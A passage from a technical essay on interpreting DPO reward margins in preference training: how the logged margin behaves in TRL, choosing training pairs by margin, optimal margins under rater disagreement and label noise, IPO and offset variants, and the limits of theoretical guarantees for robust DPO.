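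Very often both curves fall and the rejected one falls faster. With rewards of −1.0 and −3.0, the margin is 2.0 and looks healthy, yet the chosen responses have become about 22,000 times less likely. The policy separates the two responses better than before, but the probability they lost has moved to other text, which the log does not record. The Hugging Face manual treats this as close to normal, since DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses rather than by raising chosen ones. TRL offers a loss, "apo_down", that lowers both on purpose, for models that already write better responses than the chosen ones in the dataset. A falling rewards/chosen is therefore a reason to look at generated text, though it does not prove that training has failed. It is a stronger warning if the chosen responses are ones the developer wants the model to produce.

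Checking for the third case requires held-out pairs, which TRL scores with the same metrics if the user provides them. If the training margin keeps rising while the held-out loss gets worse, the policy is fitting details of the training pairs that do not generalize. The held-out margin can fail to show this, as a made-up set of ten held-out pairs illustrates.

| | Eight pairs in the right order | Two pairs in the wrong order | Average scaled margin | Average loss |
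| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier checkpoint | 1 each | −0.5 each | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Later checkpoint | 4 each | −4 each | 2.4 | 0.82 |

The average margin has more than tripled and accuracy is still 80%, but the loss is now worse than the untrained model's 0.69. The two pairs the policy gets wrong now have strongly negative margins. They add heavily to DPO's loss, but the other eight pairs outweigh them in the average margin.

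None of these readings measures the quality of the labels. In what amounts to a direct test, Deng and colleagues tuned a small model on 2,000 random pairs and used its implicit rewards to sort each full dataset. They then trained separate models on the 2,000 pairs with the most positive margins and the 2,000 with the most negative, where the small model disagreed most strongly with the label. Training loss fell about as fast on the negative pairs as on the positive ones, but the resulting models performed very differently. On UltraFeedback, the model trained on positive pairs won 89.8% of its comparisons and the one trained on negative pairs won 37.0%, against 82.9% for random pairs. On Anthropic's dialogues, the figures were 92.3%, 32.0% and 84.3%.

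A developer who accidentally swaps the chosen and rejected columns should still expect the loss to fall and the margin to rise, even though the model is learning the opposite of what the developer wanted.

### Debugging, stopping and tuning

The margin is most useful as a check that the software works. With the starting policy as the reference, the first logged margin should be zero and the first loss 0.69. A clearly different value means the policy and the reference are not computing the same thing. Someone may have loaded the wrong reference checkpoint, for example, or left on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The early version of TRL disabled dropout in both models by default. A non-zero start is expected if the user deliberately chose a different reference.

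The response pairs in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) have quality scores from a rubric, and the score gap is far larger for some pairs than for others. At the first update, the implicit margin is zero for every pair, so all pairs get the same gradient weight. A flat margin in the first few steps therefore doesn't show whether the dataset contains clear preferences.

The training margin is a poor guide to when to stop training because it has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues observe that if the pairs are separable, meaning that some setting of the parameters orders them all correctly, scaling up those parameters lowers the loss indefinitely. They conclude that training needs regularisation or early stopping. The margin may not level off until the learning-rate schedule ends. Held-out loss and accuracy are better signals, and the example above suggests watching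 both.

Similarly, choosing the tuning run with the highest logged margin fails when β differs between runs. Some methods instead set a target margin, and a sensible target depends on the data. *ξ-DPO* (2026) calculates the gaps between chosen and rejected responses under the starting policy and uses a high percentile of them as the target, the 95th for datasets with small gaps and the 99.9th for those with large ones. This avoids repeated training runs. It also avoids using the maximum gap, which is so far above the 99th percentile that it could be too high a target for ordinary pairs.

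### Choosing training pairs by margin

Developers also use margins to decide which pairs to train on, but researchers disagree about which pairs to choose. Some favor pairs with small implicit margins because the model has the most to learn from them. Others favor pairs with large margins because small or negative margins often come from bad or unlearnable pairs.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* scores each pair with an already aligned 8B model and keeps the 10% with the lowest margins. It ranks by signed value, so pairs with strongly negative margins come first, even though the paper calls negative margins undesirable. Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest margins instead. Both tested their rules on 10% of UltraFeedback and reported length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

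| Rule | Starting model | Selected 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest implicit margin (*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection*) | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Highest implicit margin (Deng and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 19.3% | 12.3% | 17.3% |
| Highest combined margin (Deng and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 19.5% | 12.3% | 17.3% |

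Selecting the lowest margins gains 0.9 points over random selection, while selecting the highest gains 7 points. The starting models differ, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but the 7-point gain is much harder to attribute to noise.

Gao and colleagues also argue against training on low-margin pairs. They trained six helper models, each on half of the dataset, and measured each model's DPO loss on the other half. A high held-out loss means a low or negative margin. Dropping the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss improved all four models they tried, and their full method raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9% to 16% over standard DPO. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* tested this method as a baseline and found that it never beat random selection on length-adjusted win rate. However, that test kept only 10% of the pairs, while Gao and colleagues kept 50%.

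Low-margin pairs may hurt performance because their labels are wrong or because they are too difficult for the model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) finds that in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. Gao and colleagues think that difficulty matters more than wrong labels. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset, performance did not recover. I don't find that test decisive, because if 40% of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. Their better evidence is that larger models did best when trained on more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model, which wrong labels alone would not obviously explain.

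Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, try to settle the dispute by combining two margins. At the optimum, the scaled implicit margin equals the true reward gap. They therefore score each pair by the size of a reward model's gap minus the size of the policy's implicit gap, and keep the pairs with the highest scores. In these pairs, the reward model scores the two responses very differently, but the policy's implicit gap is still small.

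Ignoring the signs of the two gaps is important. In one of their examples, the reward model prefers the wrong answer by 6.2 and the policy prefers the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps would give this pair a score of 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and training would push the policy towards the wrong answer. With absolute values, the score is 0.7 and the pair drops out.

Keeping the top 40% by this score beat keeping a random 40% by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 points for Gemma 2 9B on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2. It also beat selecting by either margin alone. DPO's implicit margin is zero before training, so Huang and colleagues used SimPO's length-averaged raw margin, which is not the quantity TRL logs.

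Deng and colleagues also combine the two kinds of margin, and their results show why neither is reliable alone. On a summarisation dataset, the pairs with the highest implicit margins produced a win rate of 30.8%, compared with 46.5% for random pairs and 66.3% for the pairs with the highest reward-model margins. On Anthropic's dialogues, selecting by implicit margin worked better, and selecting by reward-model margin did slightly worse than random. The combined score produced win rates of 83.3% on the summarisation dataset and 90.3% on the dialogues.

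These experiments support discarding pairs with strongly negative implicit margins, preferably after also checking them with a reward model. It is still unclear whether the best remaining pairs have large margins or margins near zero. Varying a threshold doesn't easily answer this, because it also changes the amount of data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required rubric gap from one to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

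The case for selection is weaker when the model generates its own pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule picked prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then picked the response pairs with the largest implicit margin in either direction. A judge then labelled those pairs. Selection had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each selection cycle took about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma 2B on harmlessness, where some runs with random pairs collapsed on general benchmarks but runs with selected pairs did not.

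Using the margin to label the responses as well is even riskier. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes methods for personalised writing that take the response with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. Training then strengthens the model's existing preferences. The paper warns that the training objective can improve while the personalised text gets worse.

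## What margin would an optimal policy show?

The optimal policy has a finite margin on a pair unless raters are unanimous about it, and a trained policy's margin can be either larger or smaller than the optimal one. The optimal margin depends on β and on how much better the chosen response is. The logged margin also depends on how the dataset records disagreement among raters.

### The target for one pair

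The closed form of the optimal policy gives the target directly. Subtract the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's, and Z(x) cancels:

h* = ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) / β

The optimal scaled margin is therefore the true reward gap. In the earlier example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 doubles the optimal margin between responses C and A from 2 nats to 4.

Nobody observes true rewards, but under the Bradley–Terry model they determine how often raters disagree. Let α be the share of all raters who prefer the chosen response. Then α = σ(reward gap), and inverting the sigmoid gives a reward gap of log( α/(1−α) ), the logit of α. Chen and colleagues prove the resulting formula in terms of probability ratios. In the notation used here it is

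h* = logit(α) / β

One of their two proofs uses the closed form. The other starts from the DPO loss. If a share α of the labels favour y_w, the average loss on the pair is

−α log σ(βh) − (1−α) log σ(−βh)

which is lowest when σ(βh) = α. At that point the predicted preference matches the real one, and a larger margin makes the prediction worse.

When α = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 and log 4 is 1.39, so with β = 0.1 the optimal margin is 13.9 nats. The average loss there is 0.50, which is the minimum because one label in five contradicts the majority. Doubling the margin to 27.7 nats raises the loss to 0.62, and tripling it to 41.6 raises the loss to 0.85, which is worse than the untrained model's 0.69.

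Overshooting in this sense doesn't necessarily make the text worse. A policy that doubles the optimal margin between every two responses is optimal for a β half as large. It has a higher average reward than the original optimum but also a larger KL divergence. Whether it is better overall depends on how much the developer trusts the rewards for text unlike what raters have judged.

A policy can reach the target without correcting the reference model's ranking. In the earlier example, a margin of 13.9 nats would still leave the rejected response with a log-probability 6.1 nats higher than that of the chosen response.

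### How disagreement and errors change the measured margin

Suppose we score the optimal policy with β = 0.1 on a dataset of 1,000 pairs, all with α = 0.8. If each label is the majority's choice, every pair has a margin of 13.9 nats and reward accuracy is 100%.

More often, a single rater labels each pair. On about 200 of the 1,000 pairs, that rater will side with the minority, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses and makes the margin −13.9. The expected average margin is then (0.8 − 0.2) × 13.9, or 8.3 nats, and the expected reward accuracy is 80%, even though the policy is optimal. In general, using a single label per pair multiplies the expected margin by 2α − 1.

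| Share preferring the better response (α) | Optimal scaled margin | Margin on majority labels, β = 0.1 | Expected margin with one rater per pair | Expected reward accuracy with one rater per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 90% |
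| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 99% |

A policy that reaches 95% accuracy on training pairs where raters agree only 80% of the time has probably memorised individual labels.

The logit is steep near unanimity. At β = 0.1, going from 50% to 51% agreement adds 0.4 nats to the optimal margin, while going from 98% to 99% adds 7.0. So a dataset's average agreement rate isn't enough to work out its optimal margin. If raters agree 60% of the time on half the pairs and 95% on the other half, the optimal margin on majority labels averages 16.7 nats, but putting the average agreement of 77.5% into the formula gives 12.4.

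Labelling errors lower the measured margin further. If each label flips independently with probability ε, the expected margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With one rater per pair and ε = 0.1, the optimal policy's expected margin drops from 8.3 to 6.7 nats and its expected accuracy from 80% to 74%. A reader of the log cannot tell honest disagreement from mistakes. The 1 − 2ε factor applies to held-out pairs. On training pairs, the margin shrinks less if the policy has learned some of the flipped labels.

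Errors in the training labels also change the margin at which training would settle. With α = 0.8 and a flip rate of ε = 0.1, 74% of the labels favour the better response, so DPO with unlimited data would settle at logit(0.74)/0.1, or 10.5 nats, instead of 13.9. Conservative DPO with the same ε would settle even lower, at 8.1 nats, because the errors have already moved the preference rate toward 50% and its loss moves the target further that way. Robust DPO would settle at 13.9. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that its loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. This result depends on using the right flip rate, which they propose to tune by cross-validation.

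### Why a single label has no finite target

All these targets assume that the policy learns from many labels per pair, or from pairs so similar that their labels average out. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed share of raters who prefer the chosen response is 100%, and logit(1) is infinite.

The DPO loss also has no finite optimal margin on a single label, since it keeps falling as h grows. A larger β only reduces the h needed to reach a given loss. Reducing the loss to 0.01 takes 46 nats with β = 0.1 and 4.6 nats with β = 1.

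Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They conclude that if y_w always beats y_l in the data, the optimal policy gives y_l zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. This can happen even when the true preference is far from unanimous, and they give the example of a true α of 0.8 and a few labels that happen to agree. Even with four raters per pair, all four would agree on 41% of pairs. Chen and colleagues also warn against mistaking a single recorded vote for a unanimous population, and say that a single vote calls for more samples.

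RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite rewards. Finite rewards lead to a finite optimal margin. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their experiments illustrate the argument on problems far smaller than language modelling. In one, a policy chooses among three actions, and the dataset contains one label for each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on action a at every penalty strength they tried.

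A language model's parameters each affect many pairs, rather than one parameter being free for every response, so labels that disagree on similar pairs partly cancel. Most runs also stop after at most a few passes through the data. The infinite margin therefore describes the direction in which training pushes, and the margin at the end of a run depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

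### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the logit, which has no upper limit. Their alternative, IPO (identity preference optimisation), uses the preference probability itself. It maximises the chance that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus β (τ in their notation) times the KL divergence from the reference model. The optimal margin between two responses is the difference between their chances of winning, divided by β. Since both chances lie between 0 and 1, the margin can't exceed 1/β, even if every rater agrees.

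Each labelled pair enters IPO's squared loss twice. The target for h is 1/β in the recorded order and 0 in the reverse order. Both terms constrain the same number, so their sum is smallest halfway between the two targets, at IPO's target of 1/(2β).

With IPO, the penalty again limits how far the optimal policy moves from the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and every rater prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 100% at any β. IPO's optimum gives it 99.3% with β = 0.1, 62% with β = 1 and 51% with β = 10.

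If 80% of the labels favour the first response, IPO's target falls to (2α − 1)/(2β), or 3 nats with β = 0.1. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives the same formula for a version of IPO that uses estimated preference probabilities. DPO's target for the same pair is logit(α)/β, or 13.9 nats. Each target is optimal for its own objective, so subtracting an IPO model's margin from logit(α)/β compares the model with DPO's target instead of IPO's.

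A finite target has a drawback when it is the same for every pair. In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) points out that IPO pushes the scaled margin towards ½ whatever the true reward gap is. A gap of ½ corresponds to 62% agreement, so IPO amplifies the signal from pairs with less agreement and dampens it for pairs with more. The amplification occurs only if the policy fits each label separately. Where disagreeing labels average out, IPO's target is at most a quarter of DPO's.

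*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection, which also applies to DPO. The preference data do not cover the same responses as the reference model, so neither loss handles the KL penalty properly.

### Targets for individual pairs

If each pair has an estimate of α, a loss can target logit(α)/β directly. Conservative DPO does this when the estimate replaces its fixed 1 − ε, because training on the pair then stops once the predicted preference equals the estimate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* tested this on summaries, dialogues and plans, using estimates from another language model. Conservative DPO did poorly when most labels had only moderate confidence. The paper's method, which multiplies the scaled margin inside the loss by 2α − 1, did better. It trains less strongly on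 close pairs but has no finite target unless α is exactly one half.

A simulation with 100 possible actions helps explain the result. Much of the training data came from a low-reward region. Conservative DPO reproduced the preferences accurately, but its most probable action stayed in that region, while DPO and the new method moved probability to the high-reward region. This fits the theory, because an optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps much of the reference distribution's shape. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can therefore do better with a policy that moves further from the reference than the optimal policy does.

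Other methods subtract an offset Δ from the scaled margin before applying the sigmoid, which gives the loss −log σ(βh − Δ). ODPO (DPO with an offset) uses a larger Δ for pairs with a larger quality difference. SimPO's γ is a fixed offset on a length-averaged raw margin. An offset doesn't cap the margin, although Chen and colleagues describe SimPO's target as a way to prevent over-optimisation. The loss keeps falling after the margin passes the offset, and at any given margin the gradient towards a larger one is stronger than it would be without an offset. If 80% of labels favour the better response and β = 0.1, an offset of 1 raises the margin that minimises the expected loss from 13.9 to 21.5 nats.

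There is little evidence that offsets remedy overshooting. The strength thresholds of Khorasani and colleagues are also offsets, and the fixed-scale version of their method beat DPO. But that version also averaged log-ratios over tokens, so the result doesn't show how much the thresholds contributed.

Rho's method, MADPO, first trains a reward model, then multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by a weight that depends on the reward model's estimate of the gap, g. For the basic weight, σ(cg)/σ(g), the best margin over many labels is cg/β. The coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. For example, if a pair has a gap of 0.4, with c = 2 and β = 0.1, the target margin is 8 nats instead of 4.

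For large gaps the effect is weaker than this suggests. The weight would become very large on pairs whose label strongly contradicts the reward model, so Rho fixes it at 1 there. With c = 0.5 and a gap of 3, which is large enough to trigger this rule, the basic weight would halve the target from 30 to 15 nats, but with the rule the target is 28.5. If a pair has only one label, no positive weight gives it a finite target, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes how strongly the pair affects training but not where the loss is lowest.

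In Rho's experiments on Reddit summaries with a 7-billion-parameter model, MADPO beat DPO, IPO and β-DPO at every decoding temperature tested. Its advantage over β-DPO, the strongest baseline, was about 5% at standard temperatures and 11.3% when sampling was most random. Most of the gain came from amplifying the signal on hard pairs, while dampening it on easy pairs mattered mainly for greedy decoding. On this one task, the results support raising the targets of close pairs much more than limiting the margins of clear ones.

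### When the margin gap is negative

The margin gap is the optimal margin minus the trained margin, so it is negative whenever training overshoots. The pair worked through earlier had a trained margin of 12 nats with β = 0.1. For the same policy and the same log, the gap depends on the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. If 80% prefer it, the optimal margin is 13.9 nats and the gap is 1.9. If only 70% do, the optimal margin is 8.5 nats and the gap is −3.5.

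Computing the gap therefore requires either the true rewards or the rater proportions, though statistical theory can bound it without them under assumptions about the data and the policy. Researchers know the true rewards in simulations, because they choose the reward function, but how they produce the labels also matters. Suppose a classifier gives two film reviews rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. With β = 0.1, the optimal margin is 3 nats, and Bradley–Terry labels would favour the better review 57% of the time. If the software always labels the higher-scoring review as chosen, the labels imply α = 1, and DPO keeps increasing the margin past 3 nats. The gap measured against the true reward then turns negative while the loss is still falling.

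Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets use a single rater or publish only aggregated labels, so the proportion of raters who preferred each response is rarely available. They therefore used the validation set of AlpacaFarm, which has four human votes per pair. With β = 0.1, a three-to-one vote gives a target of 11 nats. A unanimous vote would make the target infinite, so they added 0.001 to the losing share, which gives 69 nats. Adding a millionth instead would have given 138. Even with a hundred raters per pair, the standard error on a target of 13.9 nats would be about 2.5 nats.

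No realistic panel of raters would be big enough for very large margins. Bhandari and colleagues measured an average scaled margin of 14.1 on one set of harmlessness pairs. That value would be optimal for any single pair only if fewer than one rater in a million preferred the rejected response.

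## Does a small margin gap guarantee a near-optimal policy?

A small margin gap does not guarantee a near-optimal policy, because a policy can have a margin gap of zero and still earn far less reward than the optimal policy. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, enough data makes both the margin gap and the sub-optimality gap small. The sub-optimality gap is the optimal policy's expected true reward minus the trained policy's, so it matters more to someone who wants better responses. The proof does not show that a small margin gap implies a small sub-optimality gap.

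### The setting and its assumptions

In this theory, the SFT model writes both responses, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and each label then flips with probability ε, which must be below one half. Robust DPO corrects for the flips by subtracting part of the loss that the pair would have in the opposite order:

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(recorded order) − ε · L(reversed order) ] / (1 − 2ε)

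Here L is the ordinary DPO loss. With ε = 0.4, the robust loss is three times the loss in the recorded order minus twice the loss in the reversed order. A pair with a scaled margin of 1.2 has a clean loss of 0.26. Its robust loss is −2.1 if the label is not flipped, which happens 60% of the time, and 3.9 if it is. The robust loss still averages 0.26, but it is very noisy on any one pair.

The robust loss keeps pushing margins up, so one of the five assumptions behind the theoretical guarantees limits the size of the parameters to keep the margins from growing endlessly.

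| Assumption | What it does in the proof | Situation in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy is log-linear: a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, minus a constant for the prompt | Makes the margin a linear function of the parameters | Training usually changes the features too |
| Some parameter setting θ* gives the optimal policy | Gives the trained parameters a target | Nobody can check this |
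| Parameters and features have limited size | Keeps the sigmoid from becoming flat | The limit must allow for the largest margins |
| The reference model writes both responses | Ties the pairs to the reference model's own output | Pairs often come from other models |
| The covariance matrix of feature differences is invertible | Ensures that the pairs vary in every direction of feature space | Requires at least as many pairs as parameters |

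Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating a language model as log-linear by freezing everything except the last layer. This works for the probability of a single token but only roughly for that of a whole response. Each token has its own normalising constant, which depends on the tokens before it, so the constants of two responses do not cancel.

The last layer is also large. If it maps 4,096 hidden values to a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the same size as Apertus 1.0's, it has 537 million weights. The covariance matrix would then need at least 537 million preference pairs to be invertible. The calculations below use d = 4,096 parameters, a much smaller number that strongly favors the theory.

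### How close the parameters get

The first result, Theorem 4.2, bounds the distance between the trained parameters θ̂ and the optimal parameters θ*. For a log-linear policy with an invertible covariance matrix Σ̂, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ̂ ≤ C / ( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where n is the number of pairs and C is an unspecified constant. The norm on the left has a simple meaning. Take each training pair, subtract its optimal margin from its trained margin, square the difference, average over the pairs and take the square root. The result is the root-mean-square error of the individual margins, in nats.

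The proof gets the bound by dividing the size of the gradient at θ* by the curvature of the loss. Each pair's contribution to this gradient averages to zero over the random labels, so over n pairs the gradient has a size of about β√(d/n). The curvature is at least γβ²(1 − 2ε) in the directions that the data cover. Flipped labels affect the bound by flattening the loss around its minimum, which lowers the curvature.

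The constant γ is a lower limit on the slope of the sigmoid across all margins that the assumptions allow. If no score (the weighted sum of features) is larger than a in size, then

γ = 1 / ( 2 + e^(4βa) + e^(−4βa) )

With d = 4,096, n = 60,000 and β = 0.1, √(d/n) is 0.26. I take C as 1 and ignore δ. For a = 5, γ is 0.105 and the bound is about 25 nats. For a = 50, γ is about two billionths and the bound is above a billion nats.

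Even the smaller bound, 25 nats, is weaker than what the assumption already implies. If no score exceeds 5, margins must lie between −20 and 20 nats, and the errors on individual pairs cannot exceed 20 nats for any two policies whose score differences lie between −10 and 10. Reducing the bound to 1 nat would take about 37 million pairs. Changing β hardly helps, since the best value, about 0.08, still gives a bound of 23 nats.

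A limit of 5 also excludes many ordinary preferences. At β = 0.1, a margin of 20 nats corresponds to 88% agreement among raters, so the theory could not represent a pair with 95% agreement. Raising the limit to fit such pairs makes γ shrink exponentially. Bhandari and colleagues measured an average scaled margin of 14.1 on one set of harmlessness pairs. To allow that margin at β = 0.1, the bound would have to rise to about 3.5 million nats.

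Label noise has a much milder effect. A flip rate of 0.4 multiplies the error bound by 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, raising it from 25 nats to about 125. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so offsetting this increase takes 25 times as many pairs. A flip rate of 0.1 raises the bound by 25% and the number of pairs needed by 56%.

For neural networks, whose scores are not linear in the parameters, the theorem's bound includes an extra term that does not depend on n, so the bound stays above a fixed level however much data the developer collects.

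These are worst-case upper limits, and real errors may be far smaller. But a developer cannot put ordinary values into the theorem and conclude that a model is close to optimal.

### From parameter error to lost reward

Theorem 4.4 turns parameter error into lost reward. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then with high probability

sub-optimality gap ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖

The norm is the one above with a small regularising term λ added to Σ̂. The argument has three steps:

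1. The difference in expected reward is at most r_max times a distance between the two policies' distributions. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance by the square root of their KL divergence.
2. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the variance of the error in the scores, calculated for responses from a policy somewhere between the trained and optimal ones.
3. The training pairs only show how features vary under the SFT model. The proof therefore multiplies by √κ, where κ is the largest ratio, across all policies and directions, between a policy's feature variance and the SFT model's.

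The number κ measures coverage. If the SFT model almost never varies some feature, such as whether an answer cites evidence, the pairs contain little information about that feature's value. If a policy varies the feature a lot, κ is large, and the policy could lose much more reward than its error on the training pairs suggests.

Chowdhury and colleagues argue that κ can be of order d. With κ = 4,096 and a parameter error of 25 nats, the theorem's upper bound on the lost reward is about 1,100 times r_max, although the lost reward can never exceed r_max. Lowering the bound to a tenth of r_max would take roughly 8 trillion pairs, again with the unknown constants set to 1. If the sample covariance is not invertible, the guarantee also improves more slowly, because one term shrinks only with the fourth root of n. Halving that term takes 16 times the data instead of four.

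### The margin-gap lemma

Lemma 4.5 gives a similar bound for the margin gap:

M(π*) − M(π̂) = O( 1/√λ_min(Σ̂) · 1/( γβ(1 − 2ε) ) · √(d/n) )

M is the margin on pairs with clean labels. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂, λ_min(Σ̂), is close to zero if the pairs barely vary in some direction. Appendix A.6 gives the short proof.

First, the reference model's log-probabilities cancel, and so do the normalising constants, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Writing f for a policy's score and e(y) for f*(y) − f̂(y), the error in the score of response y, this leaves

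margin gap = average of [ e(y_w) − e(y_l) ]

Next, the proof replaces the signed errors by their sizes:

margin gap ≤ average of [ |e(y_w)| + |e(y_l)| ]

If features have length at most L, a change in the parameters can change a score by at most L times the length of the change. Both terms together are therefore at most 2L‖θ* − θ̂‖, and inserting the parameter bound completes the proof. (The appendix uses LB instead of L, where B limits the length of the parameter vector, but this only changes a constant.)

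The inequalities show that a small parameter error gives a small margin gap. They can't be reversed to show that a small gap implies a small error, because the second step discards the signs. The gap may be small because large positive and negative errors cancelled in the average.

For log-linear policies, the margin gap is exactly (θ* − θ̂) · v, where v is the average feature vector of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. The gap therefore depends only on the parameter error along v. With 4,096 parameters, errors in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to v can be any size without changing the gap.

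### Are the two gaps of the same order?

After the lemma, Chowdhury and colleagues say that the margin and sub-optimality gaps are "roughly of the same order" when the data have good coverage. They are comparing upper bounds on the two gaps. Both bounds contain γ, β, ε and √(d/n), and both grow as the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance shrinks. But two quantities can have similar upper bounds without being close to each other.

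A policy can have a small margin gap and still be far from optimal. In one example, each of two prompts has a good response with a reward of 2 and a bad response with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of 50%, and β is 1, so the optimal margin is 2 nats on both prompts. The trained policy has margins of 6 and −2 nats.

| | Optimal margin | Trained margin | Optimal policy's expected reward | Trained policy's expected reward |
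| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First prompt | 2 | 6 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| Second prompt | 2 | −2 | 1.76 | 0.24 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 1.12 |

The margin gap is zero, but the root-mean-square error of the margins is 4 nats, and the policy prefers the bad response on half the prompts. The reference model already earns 1.00 on average, so the trained policy has gained only 15% of the available improvement. A log-linear policy with one parameter per prompt can produce these margins, and the two pairs vary in both directions of its feature space, so better coverage would not rule out the example.

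The policy can even be worse than the reference model. With four such prompts and trained margins of 14, −2, −2 and −2, the average is again 2 nats and the gap is again zero, but the expected reward falls to 0.68.

A policy can also have a large margin gap and a nearly optimal expected reward. With the same rewards and reference model but β set to 0.1, the optimal margin rises to 20 nats. A policy with a margin of 10 nats then has a margin gap of 10, yet it already chooses the good response more than 99.99% of the time. Its expected reward is less than 0.0001 below the optimal policy's, because a larger margin can barely increase a probability that is already so close to 1.

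DPO would not settle on the policy in the table if it had plenty of data on both prompts. That policy's average DPO loss would be 1.30, compared with 0.37 for the optimal policy and 0.69 for the untrained one. Since training software logs the loss beside the margin, a developer could notice this failure. The example shows that a small gap doesn't guarantee a good policy, but it doesn't show how often trained models fail this way. In a milder real case, the harmlessness-trained model of Bhandari and colleagues had a high average margin on helpfulness pairs but a reward accuracy close to chance.

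A small margin gap would be more informative if the policy undershot the optimal margin on every pair, since errors of the same sign can't cancel. With a gap of 1 nat, for example, at most a tenth of the pairs could fall more than 10 nats short. But checking this condition requires knowing the optimal margin of each pair, and anyone who knew those margins could calculate the squared errors directly.

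### The experiments with noisy labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film reviews and dialogues. For the reviews, GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations of the first 20 tokens of each review, and a sentiment classifier's scores served as the true reward. This gave 10,000 training pairs and 2,000 evaluation pairs. The researchers then reversed 40% of the labels at random.

The table shows the average reward of generated reviews after training on the noisy labels. The second column, which is not from the paper, gives the margin that minimises each loss with unlimited data if β is 0.1.

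| Method | Margin with the lowest expected loss (nats) | Reward after 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust DPO | No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC (hinge loss) | 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99, so robust DPO recovered all the performance lost to noise, at least on this task, though it was given the exact flip rate. The correction also helped reinforcement learning. On the noisy labels, a policy trained with a standard reward model scored 0.78, and one trained with a robust reward model scored 0.94.

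The second column suggests that the ranking reflects how far each method pushes away from the reference model. After 1,000 steps, the methods that push furthest have the highest rewards, apart from a difference of 0.01 between the last two. Pushing further helps on this task because more positive sentiment is always better.

However, these labels do not fit the theory. Before the random flips, the review with the higher classifier score was always the chosen one, so robust DPO had an infinite target margin instead of the finite one that Bradley–Terry labels imply. The result is good evidence for the method on this task, but it does not test the margin-gap lemma.

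The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, whose real flip rate is unknown. The researchers tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1 because it gave the best evaluation accuracy. They measured how much each method improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, relative to the SFT model. With GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 24.3% for robust DPO, 22.2% for DPO and 18.3% for conservative DPO. With Llama 2 7B, it was 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%. The paper gives no error bars, and the difference between robust DPO and DPO on the smaller model is small.

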